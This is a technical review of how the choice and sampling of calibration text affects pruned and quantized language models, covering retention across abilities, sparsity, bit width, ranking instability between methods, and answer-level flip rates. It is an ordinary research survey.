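The two suites also overlap. The held-out code tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, reuse problems from the main suite's HumanEval and MBPP but check the programs more strictly. Without code in either total, the rank correlation is 0.89 on LLaMA and 0.71 on Qwen, so the agreement is weaker but isn't due only to the shared problems.

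A single group of main-suite scores usually predicts the held-out total less well. The next table gives each group's rank correlation with that total for the same six strategies.

| Main-suite score | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Code | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Maths | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Commonsense | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| General | −0.37 | 0.09 |

The code score predicts the held-out order as well as the total score does because the versions differ most in code, so code largely determines that order. This might not hold for another model or another set of calibration texts. The commonsense and general scores, which resemble what people most often check after pruning, are poor predictors of the held-out order.

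The models calibrated on GSM8K show most clearly why testing one ability is not enough. On the held-out suite, the LLaMA version kept 84.5% of its maths score but only 7.0% of its code score, and the Qwen version kept 88.6% and 27.2%. The maths ability carried over to problems from other sources, so calibration had not just prepared the model for one benchmark. An engineer who tested only maths, even on new problems, would therefore miss the severe loss of coding ability.

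Even two tests of the same ability can give different results. C4 gave LLaMA the highest general score of any strategy on the main suite but the lowest on the held-out suite, where the general tasks were answering questions about a passage and questions from web searches. Kendall's τ for the general scores was −0.07, indicating essentially no agreement. However, the strategies' held-out general scores were fairly close together, and C4 remained one of the best strategies for general tasks on Qwen.

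Scores on the main suite also poorly predicted how much ability survived pruning. With C4 calibration, LLaMA kept 14.5% of its maths score on the main suite and 55.2% on the held-out one. The held-out maths tests are simple arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice questions, so a damaged model can still score points on them.

### Calibration text that resembles the training data

C4's poor results seem to conflict with an earlier, much-cited finding. Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models*, concluded that calibration works best with text that resembles the model's training data. They chose DCLM-7B, whose training text is public, and compared that text as calibration data with C4, Wikipedia and SlimPajama, a mix of web pages, books, papers and code. They drew every calibration sample 20 times.

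With Wanda and the 2:4 pattern, average accuracy was 62.9% when the calibration text came from the model's own training data, 62.5% with C4, 62.3% with SlimPajama and 61.0% with Wikipedia. The sources rank in the same order by how much they overlap with the training data in short word sequences. Wikipedia scored lowest even though it is usually considered the cleanest of the four, so Ji and colleagues concluded that similarity to the training data matters more than quality. For the weaker sources, increasing the calibration text from 64 to 2,048 samples changed accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

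They also found that the gap between the best and worst calibration source grows with sparsity, from under 0.1 points below 50% sparsity to 0.5 points at 50% and 2.3 points at 60%. At 60%, calibrating on Wikipedia or SlimPajama gave worse results than magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and needs no calibration text. That result may be specific to DCLM-7B. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen pruned to 60% sparsity kept 14.5% of its ability with magnitude pruning and at least 47.6% with Wanda.

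Similarity to the training data is not the full explanation either. When Ji and colleagues calibrated on the model's own continuations of short text snippets, accuracy at 60% sparsity was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than with the real training text. They suggest that a model's own writing contains only patterns it has learned well, while its training text also includes some it did not learn.

The apparent conflict comes largely from the choice of tests. Ji and colleagues scored their models on six commonsense benchmarks and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and compared only general-purpose text. Their method, SGS, is one of the six strategies in the rank comparison above. On LLaMA it kept 85.3% of commonsense ability, as much as the balanced mixture, but only 19.0% of code ability and 16.6% of maths ability. Their rule may well hold in a broader form, because Meta trained LLaMA on a lot of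 code and maths as well as web pages, so a balanced mixture might resemble its training data more closely than C4 does.

### Calibration text that matches the task

If web text underrepresents code and maths, an engineer who wants a coding model might calibrate on code. He et al. tested this by pruning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT. They calibrated on either WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or questions from one of three subjects, and measured plain accuracy.

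| Calibration text | Commonsense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 41.9% | 19.2% | 15.3% |
| Commonsense questions | 45.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Maths questions | 39.6% | 23.6% | 14.2% |
| Code questions | 39.0% | 16.8% | 19.3% |

Calibrating on one subject's questions raised accuracy on that subject by three to four points and lowered it on the other two. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and with Wanda. The choice among general text collections mattered much less, and WikiText, C4 and SlimPajama gave results within a point of each other on every ability.

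These results agree with those of Xu and colleagues on the main trade-off, but not on maths data or C4. Maths questions slightly lowered code accuracy for He and colleagues, whereas GSM8K and MetaMath raised it for Xu and colleagues. The two groups used different maths collections and different versions of Llama, and neither tested which difference was responsible. He and colleagues recommend C4 for preserving code, although its advantage over WikiText with SparseGPT was only half a point. Xu and colleagues found C4 and Wikipedia equally good for code at 40% sparsity, but at 60% C4 was the worst source they listed.

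Other studies cast doubt on whether matching the calibration text to the task helps. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) reports that C4 is dependable but not the best choice, and that calibrating on a task's own data does not always give the best score on that task. *Frequency Matters* found the same with Wanda at 25% sparsity. With its own method of choosing samples, for example, the pruned Llama model scored 76.3% on GSM8K after calibration on maths text and 76.9% after calibration on general text. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so each score has a standard error of over one percentage point, which is larger than the 0.6-point difference. Such light pruning also did very little damage, so well-matched text could not have helped much.

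*Frequency Matters* also reports that a calibration set drawn from several domains works better than one drawn from any single domain, as Xu and colleagues later found at higher sparsity. Its evidence under Wanda is weak. With the multi-domain set, the pruned Llama model averaged 64.5% over 11 tasks, above the unpruned model's 63.4%. Nearly all of the advantage comes from one task, a version of MMLU without the maths questions, on which the pruned model scored 76.4% and the unpruned one 62.3%. No other calibration text produced a similar score on that task. With a more typical 62.5% there, the average would be 63.2%, barely above the result for the best single domain.

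A flat score across calibration texts may also mean that the test cannot detect any difference. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) compared how much the calibration text affects results on different tasks. The effect was strong for sentiment classification and easy science questions, while tasks that involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing seemed robust. One of these tasks, WiC, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy on WiC was between 49.8% and 50.3% whatever the calibration text, about the same as random guessing.

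### Reasoning models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering lose a lot of accuracy at sparsities that look safe on ordinary benchmarks. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The tests below are GSM8K; 60 problems from AIME, a hard school maths competition; and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

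| Calibration text | GSM8K | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 93.0% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| C4 | 89.4% | 21.7% | 26.6% |
| Maths problems with textbook solutions | 90.8% | 31.3% | 24.4% |
| Maths problems with the model's own reasoning | 91.6% | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| The same, selected for difficulty and length | 91.1% | 39.2% | 38.8% |

After calibration on C4, the model kept 96% of its GSM8K score but only half of its AIME score. Both benchmarks test maths, so breaking results down by subject alone would not have revealed the loss on AIME's harder questions.

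Textbook solutions helped with maths but not with science, as the other studies would suggest. The model's own reasoning helped with both, even though the problems were still all maths. When Xiang and colleagues cut the thinking from this text and kept only the final solutions, the benefit over textbook solutions disappeared. A stronger model's reasoning also worked less well, especially on GPQA. The benefit to science seems to have come from the model's own way of working through a problem. They did not test whether this benefit extends to code.

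*Think Before You Prune* (2025), a separate paper with a very similar title, offers a possible explanation. Standard calibration measures which weights matter when the model reads text, but a reasoning model does most of its computation while generating text.

The scores in the last row of the table are probably somewhat inflated, because Xiang and colleagues chose which difficulty and length to select by comparing scores on AIME, GPQA and other benchmarks, and then reported results on the same benchmarks. Each AIME score also has a standard error of about six points because the benchmark has 60 problems. Selection gave a smaller gain on a second model, based on Llama, raising its average score by 1.4 points under SparseGPT. The advantage of calibrating on the model's own reasoning rather than C4 is much larger and held for both models.

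The pruned models also wrote longer answers to hard problems, and those with the worst losses wrote the most. Longer answers may offset part of the savings from pruning a reasoning model.

### Pruning whole experts

Salim and colleagues pruned experts from gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. They found that C4 worked about as well for calibration as a set of competition maths problems, and that every pruned version outperformed the original.

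| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| Competition maths | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% |
| Private Chinese collection, many subjects | 40.5% | 61.1% |

Calibrating on maths problems again gives a score about two points higher on the maths test than calibrating on C4, and about three points lower on the general test. There was no code test, although coding was the ability that collapsed when Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4 and removed experts from other models.

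Deleting experts is unlikely to have made the model more knowledgeable. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the MMLU gain, because the benchmark has about 14,000 questions and the standard error of a score is under half a point. The low starting scores may result from the scoring method, since OpenAI built gpt-oss-20b to reason before it answers and the usual way of scoring MMLU does not let it. Removing experts may have raised the score by changing which options the model favours when it has to answer immediately.

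*Frequency Matters* reports a similar rise, which supports this suspicion. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored an implausibly low 33.8% on the non-maths part of MMLU before pruning and around 36% after it, depending on the calibration text. Llama started from a normal 62.3% and stayed within about a point of it, apart from the one odd score of 76.4%. A score that rises after pruning is therefore a reason to check the baseline. Having both the original and pruned models write out their answers would show whether the gain is real.

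Salim and colleagues report neither the number of experts kept in this comparison nor error bars. Elsewhere they found that scores were best with about three-quarters of the experts, matched the original with about half, and fell sharply below that. Their results are good evidence that gpt-oss-20b tolerates light expert pruning on multiple-choice tests, but much weaker evidence that the calibration text does not matter.

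### The language of the calibration text

*Investigating Language-Specific Calibration For Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models* points out that most pruning research calibrates on English, even when the model serves many languages. Whether this does harm seems to depend on how heavily the model is pruned.

Salim and colleagues calibrated on English and tested in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. With moderate pruning, English calibration remained competitive in all seven languages. When they removed more experts, performance fell faster with English calibration than with calibration in the test language. *Frequency Matters*, which pruned lightly, also found no benefit from matching the calibration language to the test language. Its models sometimes did better on Spanish questions after calibration on Chinese text than on Spanish text, and vice versa.

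He and colleagues, who compressed their models harder, found instead that calibrating in the language of the test gave better results on a multilingual benchmark than calibrating in English. The difference in compression is a plausible explanation but an unproven one, because none of these studies varied both language and sparsity over a wide range on several models. A hospital that works in Portuguese could reasonably start with a lightly pruned, English-calibrated model, provided it tests the model in Portuguese.

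### Does sparsity explain the disagreements?

Sparsity explains part of the differences between studies. Ji and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each removed more weights while keeping their models, tests and calibration texts fixed, and both found that the choice of calibration text mattered more as sparsity rose. This accounts for much of the contrast between *Frequency Matters*, where the choice barely mattered at 25% sparsity, and the collapse of code at 60%. Williams and Aletras had already shown that calibration data can substantially affect compressed models.

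But the studies still disagree when the sparsity is the same. The next table compares three of them, all using Wanda at 50%.

| Study | Tests | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, DCLM-7B | Commonsense and MMLU | 69.07 | 69.62 | 0.55 |
| Xu and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B | General, commonsense, code, maths | 61.20 | 66.36 | 5.16 |
| Xiang and colleagues, Qwen reasoning model | Maths and science with long reasoning | 45.4 | 58.0 | 12.6 |

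The middle row gives retention and the others give accuracy, so the gaps are only roughly comparable, but the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. Differences between the models may explain some of this. The studies also differ in their texts and tests. The first compared only general-purpose text and used only multiple-choice tests, while the other two included specialised text and required written solutions. Heavier pruning makes the choice of calibration text matter more, but whether the effect is detected depends on the tests used.

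The percentage of weights removed is also a crude measure of how heavy the pruning is. With Wanda and C4, LLaMA kept 61% of its ability when half its weights were zero in any position, but only 34% when the zeros followed the 2:4 pattern that makes the model run faster, the same as at 60% sparsity without the pattern. Results for freely placed zeros at 50% are therefore a poor guide to 2:4 models, the 50%-sparse models that people have most reason to use.

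## Quantized models and the dispute over calibration data

The wrong calibration text can ruin a pruned model's ability to code or do maths, but researchers disagree about whether the choice matters for quantized models. Williams and Aletras reported that performance varied substantially between calibration sets, while Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, found almost no variation in newer models. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the largest effects Williams and Aletras reported came from pruning. But newer experiments show that narrow calibration text can badly damage a 4-bit model, and that drawing a different sample of ordinary web text can change which of two quantization methods looks better.

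### Quantization results in the first study

Williams and Aletras compressed nine models from the LLaMA, Vicuna (a chat version of LLaMA) and OPT families. They drew ten calibration sets from each of five sources: C4, news articles, Wikipedia and two collections made for training language models. They used each set to compress every model separately with two pruning methods and two 4-bit quantization methods, GPTQ and SpQR. SpQR keeps outlier weights at higher precision. They scored the resulting 1,800 models on ten tests, mostly of commonsense reasoning. The uncompressed LLaMA-7B averaged 64.3%.

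| Method | LLaMA-7B average, worst to best source | Gap between best and worst of 50 sets, across models |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 63.1% to 63.3% | 0.9 to 1.6 points |
| SpQR, 4 bits | 63.8% to 64.1% | 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 52.0% to 54.0% | 2.4 to 4.8 points |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 52.2% to 52.7% | 0.6 to 2.9 points |

The nine-point range on RTE, their most striking example, came from SparseGPT. They concluded themselves that quantization is generally less sensitive than pruning.

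With GPTQ, the source of the calibration text added little variation in scores beyond that from random sampling. Scores for LLaMA and Vicuna models typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points within a single source. The highest and lowest of 50 random values usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so random sampling alone would give a range of 0.9 to 1.35 points. The actual ranges for these models were 0.9 to 1.3 points.

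A range of one point is small, but GPTQ lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. The random draw of calibration data could therefore halve the apparent loss or increase it by half.

Perplexity sometimes changed when accuracy did not. Calibrating GPTQ on news articles raised LLaMA-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.09 to 5.34, while the other four sources raised it only to 5.21 or 5.22. Average accuracy was between 66.0% and 66.2% with all five sources.

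### Random punctuation as calibration text

Paglieri and colleagues changed the text much more drastically. They tested OPT-6.7B, three generations of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the 35-billion-parameter Command-R. They quantized the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, and both weights and activations to 8 bits with SmoothQuant.

The first experiment replaced RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, with random punctuation marks. At 4 bits, OPT got clearly worse, but the other five models did about as well as before. The second used the full test data of two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and PIQA, including the answers, for calibration and then tested the models on the same questions. Even this gave no statistically significant gain. The third used translations of the same sentences into many languages for calibration and tested the models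 in English. Calibrating on most languages with non-Latin alphabets severely damaged OPT at 4 bits, while the newer models were little affected. At 8 bits, the choice of calibration text didn't affect even OPT.

Paglieri and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers. OPT has the largest extreme activations of the six models, and their pattern changes with the language of the text, so an unusual calibration text is a misleading guide to which inputs are large. In the newer models, the pattern is similar across texts. They suspect that OPT's outliers result mainly from the 16-bit number format used in its training; later models were trained in a more robust format.

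These experiments tested few abilities. They measured only perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on three English multiple-choice benchmarks of commonsense and science. Scores of this kind also barely changed when Xu and colleagues' pruned models lost their ability to write programs. The language experiment shows that calibrating on other languages does little harm to English, but not whether calibrating on English harms other languages.

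The tests could also have missed small effects. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. For most of the GPTQ models in the first study, the best and worst of 50 calibration sets differed by less than that. The measurements therefore agree fairly well, and the dispute is largely about whether to call a one-point range substantial.

Paglieri and colleagues also object that most of the variation in the first study lies within two standard deviations and may not be statistically significant. For a difference between sources, the relevant measure is the standard error of the averages, which is smaller than the standard deviation because each average covers ten calibration sets. Vicuna-7B quantized with GPTQ averaged 63.2% when calibrated on RedPajama and 62.7% when calibrated on news, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points. The standard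 error of the difference is therefore √(0.2² + 0.3²) / √10, or about 0.11 points. The half-point difference is more than four times as large, so it is probably real, though few users would notice it.

### Medical abstracts and company emails

An older, often-cited test found a larger effect, but on a model that now looks unusual. In 2023, Lin and colleagues used GPTQ and their own method, AWQ, to quantize OPT-6.7B to 3 bits. They calibrated on either medical abstracts from PubMed or emails from Enron, then measured perplexity on separate documents from both sources.

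| Calibration text | GPTQ on PubMed | GPTQ on Enron | AWQ on PubMed | AWQ on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 32.48 | 50.41 | 32.56 | 45.07 |
| Enron | 34.81 | 45.52 | 33.16 | 44.57 |

Calibrating on the other source raised perplexity by 2.3 or 4.9 for GPTQ but by only 0.5 or 0.6 for AWQ. This supports the argument that AWQ is less prone to overfitting.

The first row also shows that testing a model on the kind of text used to calibrate it can be misleading. With medical abstracts as calibration data, the GPTQ model did very slightly better than the AWQ model on other medical abstracts, but its perplexity on emails was more than five points higher.

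These figures probably overstate the risk for a current 4-bit model, because 3 bits is harsher than the usual 4 and OPT-6.7B is the one model Paglieri and colleagues later found to be highly sensitive. Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. When Williams and Aletras pruned Vicuna-7B with SparseGPT using ten samples of news articles, perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.18 around a mean of 12.72, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

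### Calibrating on reasoning problems

AWQ proved less robust in *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), where it was calibrated on reasoning problems. To test whether such text would improve reasoning in compressed models, von Rad and colleagues replaced the default calibration text with equal numbers of training problems from GSM8K, MATH (competition maths) and ARC-Challenge. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the change for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. AWQ stored the weights at 4 bits, and SparseGPT removed half of them.

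| Test | Llama, AWQ | Qwen, AWQ | Llama, SparseGPT | Qwen, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.31 → 77.94 | 86.58 → 84.53 | 36.92 → 55.04 | 74.91 → 80.06 |
| MATH-500 | 22.00 → 21.60 | 72.20 → 73.80 | 8.40 → 12.00 | 43.20 → 59.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.31 → 28.28 | 29.80 → 29.80 | 22.20 → 24.75 | 28.20 → 27.27 |
| MMLU | 61.22 → 61.22 | 70.75 → 67.95 | 48.33 → 56.94 | 66.65 → 66.12 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.22 → 51.88 | 54.35 → 42.49 | 42.15 → 48.46 | 49.06 → 50.85 |
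| HellaSwag | 79.15 → 72.51 | 79.55 → 54.67 | 71.66 → 70.89 | 75.35 → 71.12 |

The pruned models improved a lot at maths, while the quantized models' reasoning changed little overall. The exception is Llama's 4.6-point gain on GSM8K, nearly three standard errors. But Qwen's accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, fell from 79.55% to 54.67% (the paper's text gives 54.57%). HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so chance cannot explain a 25-point drop. Qwen also lost 12 points on ARC-Challenge, even though a third of the calibration problems came from that benchmark's training questions.

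Von Rad and colleagues note this collapse but still conclude that quantization is much less sensitive to calibration data than pruning is. Their conclusion fits the reasoning scores, where the new text helped the pruned models and did little for the quantized ones. But on HellaSwag, the quantized Qwen lost 25 points and the pruned one lost four, so calibration text can seriously harm a model even when it brings no benefit.

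The cause is unclear. Qwen lost less than three points on MMLU, so lost knowledge alone does not explain the result. The test software usually compares the probabilities of whole answers for HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, but only those of the answer letters for MMLU. Quantization may therefore have damaged the model's ability to judge running text, which maths problems would represent poorly. This one compression run may also have been faulty, since the experiment used a single quantization method, with no repeat runs reported. However, Llama also lost almost seven points on HellaSwag, and He and colleagues saw AWQ's coding accuracy change by nearly eight points when they changed only the number of calibration samples.

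This result doesn't directly contradict Paglieri and colleagues, who didn't test Qwen or use HellaSwag. They did use ARC-Challenge, but Llama's score on it changed by only 1.3 points, which they would have counted as noise.

### Redrawing the sample

Singh (2026) made a much smaller change in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, keeping C4 as the source and varying only which passages were sampled. Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ at 4 bits on eight combinations of four models and two benchmarks. Each combination was tested with five random seeds, which were used to choose the passages. For each seed, both methods received the same 128 passages, the usual number, in the same order.

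In the table, the gap is the difference between the two methods' average scores over the five seeds. The range is the difference between one method's best and worst scores across those seeds. All three are in percentage points.

| Model and test | Gap between methods | GPTQ range | AWQ range | Did the better method change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | No |
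| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | Yes |

The better method changed with the seed in five of the eight combinations. In seven, at least one method's range equaled or exceeded the gap between the methods. Singh had decided in advance that three reversals would be enough to support the hypothesis that the draw can change the ranking.

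The MMLU results are stronger evidence than the GSM8K results because MMLU has 14,042 questions, while Singh used 1,000 for GSM8K. MMLU scores varied between seeds by 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as the limited number of questions would explain. On GSM8K, the variation between seeds was about as large as the number of questions would explain. Three of the five reversals occurred on GSM8K, and a different set of questions might have changed some of them.

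The ranges are also surprisingly wide. When GPTQ quantized the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the model's MMLU score varied by 6.4 points across calibration samples drawn from the same collection of web text, four times the largest range that Williams and Aletras found for any quantized model. Williams and Aletras used larger models and averaged scores over ten tests, so gains on one could offset losses on another. Neither study tested how much of the difference model size and averaging explain.

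### How stable scores can give unstable rankings

Even when a method's score varies little between calibration sets, that variation can make it unclear whether the method is better than another, because the gap between methods is often tiny too.

In the first study, for example, GPTQ calibrated on C4 gave LLaMA-13B an average accuracy of 66.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and SpQR gave it 66.4% with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both methods are very stable, but if their accuracies vary independently and are roughly normally distributed, the difference between them has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. GPTQ would then score higher in about one comparison in five, despite its lower average. In a series of five comparisons, the winner would change at least once nearly two-thirds of the time.

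On LLaMA-7B, SpQR's advantage was 0.9 points and the variation was similar, so a reversal would be very rare. Similarly, in Singh's experiment, the two methods differed by 9.7 points on GSM8K with the smallest Qwen model, and the same method won with every seed.

Paglieri and colleagues could not have seen such reversals because they examined each method separately and did not redraw samples from the same source. Their finding that most models tolerate unusual text does not show which of two similar methods will score higher on a given draw.

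Averaging over several draws makes the ranking of methods more stable. Singh repeatedly resampled the seeds and test questions and checked whether the ranking of the five-seed averages changed. In six of the eight combinations, the ranking stayed the same in more than 95% of resamples, including three combinations in which the better method had varied by seed. The two unstable combinations were both on GSM8K. Five seeds are too few to show how many draws are enough in general, but a single draw is a poor basis for choosing between two methods with similar scores.

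### Bit width

Quantized models depend more on calibration data when they use fewer bits per weight. Lin and colleagues compared AWQ with round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration text, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The original model had a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text. Quantizing it to 4 bits raised this to 5.73 with round-to-nearest and 5.60 with AWQ, a difference of only 0.13. At 3 bits the figures were 6.66 and 6.24, a difference of 0.42. At 2 bits, round-to-nearest raised the perplexity of a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 12.47 to over 193,000, while GPTQ, which also uses calibration text, kept it to 28.15.

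Quantizing with calibration data can also produce a worse model than simply rounding each weight to the nearest value. On the original LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, GPTQ, which uses calibration text, had a perplexity of 8.81, compared with 7.01 for round-to-nearest. Processing the weights in a different order lowered GPTQ's perplexity to 6.53, so the calibration text was not the only cause of the worse result.

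The same pattern of slow decline followed by collapse appears in a recent model. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, tested ready-made files of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in August 2026. The original takes up 55 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the compressed files ranged from 29 gigabytes at 8 bits to 6.2 at 1 bit. Three benchmarks covered different kinds of work:

- **Terminal-Bench 2.1** has 89 programming tasks that the model carries out as an agent over many steps. The 4-bit file, at 17 gigabytes, matched the 16-bit model, while the 2-bit file did noticeably worse.
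- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 science questions. Scores changed little down to 4 bits and were slightly lower at 2 bits. At 1 bit the model did about as well as random guessing, and longer reasoning made it worse.
- **IFBench** has 300 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. Scores did not change noticeably even at 2 bits.

These samples are large enough to detect a collapse in performance but too small to establish that two models are equally good. At a pass rate of 70%, a score on 89 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so the 4-bit model could be several points worse than the original without the test detecting it. On programming tasks that the 2-bit model and the original both solved, the 2-bit model wrote about a quarter more tokens, a difference its scores don't reflect.

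Migdał varied the number of bits and did not compare calibration texts. The 1-bit files also came from a newer version of the quantization procedure, so bit width was not the only difference. The results still show at which bit widths good calibration has the most damage to prevent. In llama.cpp, an importance matrix has restored broken 2- and 3-bit files.

### When the choice of calibration text matters

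At 8 bits, users can usually ignore the choice of calibration data, since even random punctuation did no measurable harm. At 4 bits, a broad sample of ordinary text is a reasonable default for a recent model if the user can accept a difference of a few points on some tests. The evidence for this default comes mostly from English multiple-choice questions and grade-school maths, with much less from programming and languages other than English.

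The choice of calibration text needs more care at 3 bits or fewer, and at 4 bits when the text is narrow. An engineer who calibrates on maths problems should also test tasks unlike maths, because Qwen's reasoning scores did not reveal its 25-point loss on HellaSwag. Anyone who downloads a quantized model without knowing what text it was calibrated on should do the same.

The particular draw of calibration data matters most when choosing between two methods or two files with similar scores. Repeating the compression is fairly quick. Von Rad and colleagues needed 10 minutes to quantize an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GPTQ and about 17 minutes with AWQ, so five draws of each would take a little over two hours, plus testing time. If the average scores still differ by less than the scores vary between draws, speed or memory use is a better reason to choose one method over the other.

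## Comparing the two models answer by answer

Two models with the same average accuracy may answer different questions correctly. Average accuracy counts only how many answers are correct, so each question that the compressed model newly gets wrong cancels one that it newly gets right. To find these changes, an evaluator has to run both models on the same questions and compare their answers one by one.

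### Four outcomes for each question

For any question, the baseline model is either right or wrong, and so is the compressed one. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 700 | 60 (broken) | 760 |
| Baseline wrong | 50 (healed) | 190 | 240 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

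Compression broke 60 answers and healed 50. If b is the number of broken answers, h the number healed and n the number of questions, then

flip rate = (b + h) / n and net change = (h − b) / n

Here the flip rate is 11% and the net change is −1 percentage point. The two accuracies, 76% and 75%, show only the difference between the numbers of broken and healed answers, not their sum. If compression had healed 60 answers instead of 50, the accuracies would be identical even though 12% of the answers would have flipped.

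Retention, the compressed model's score as a percentage of the baseline's, has the same weakness. Retention here is 98.7%, but the compressed model correctly answers only 700 of the 760 questions the baseline got right, or 92.1%.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed the flip rate to measure how much compression changes a model. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and ran seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the 16-bit models, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused few flips. Removing whole layers or pruning with Wanda also steadily increased flips while barely changing accuracy on MMLU.

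Harder tests had more flips. One 4-bit format flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physics.

Dutta and colleagues do not count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip. On open-ended questions, two models rarely write exactly the same wrong answer, so counting these changes would inflate the number of flips. The omission matters more on multiple-choice tests, where including these changes would raise the total by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU.

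### Flips in published test results

Singh looked for flips in results that others had already published. Some organisations release a model's answer to every test question along with its score, which let Singh make 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their baselines. Each comparison covers one compressed model on one task, such as a single MMLU subject. The models have between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. Singh paired two answers only if both models had received exactly the same prompt, and discarded some published pairs because the two models had answered different questions.

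| | Community files from 2023-era models | Releases from one vendor | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 | 1,707 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Median size of net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| First median divided by second | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

The median flip rate is about five times the median net change. Calculating the ratio separately for each comparison, excluding those with no net change, gives a median of 3.85. The vendor's newer releases flipped about a third as many answers as the community files, but their accuracy scores understated the flips by the same factor.

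In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline. All but 17 of these still contained flips, and the median flip rate among the 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case was a 7-billion-parameter model compressed with GPTQ and tested on an MMLU subject with 198 questions. After compression, 34 answers (17.17%) changed from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right, so about a third of the answers flipped. Singh warns that this case is far from typical and that an exact tie is more likely to occur by chance on such a short test.

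The factor of five also depends on the length of the tests. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, 24 flips on a 200-question test would typically leave a net change of about √24, or five questions. On a 2,000-question test with the same flip rate, 240 flips would leave a net change of about 15, so the ratio of flips to net change would rise from about 5 to about 15. Many of Singh's comparisons use short tests, so longer tests could well have a higher ratio. The sample is also not representative of compressed models in general, because it contains only results that someone chose to publish.

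Differences in individual answers cancel out even more between two compressed versions of the same model. In Singh's own experiment, the GPTQ and AWQ versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points on GSM8K. Only the GPTQ version was right on 9.12% of the questions, and only the AWQ version was right on 8.54%. Across the eight combinations of model and test, the flip rate was typically 12.7 times the gap in accuracy.

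### Why losses and gains nearly balance

Compression corrects almost as many answers as it makes wrong. This seems odd because, on a four-option question, any change to a correct answer produces an error, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it.

Dutta and colleagues explain this by how strongly the model prefers its answer. They measured the answer's lead, which is the probability of the most likely option minus that of the second most likely. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the lead averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to overturn a small lead, so wrong answers change more often. In a 4-bit version of this model, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. Across their models and methods, wrong answers changed about 1.5 to 5 times as often as right ones.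 When a wrong answer changes, it becomes correct more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

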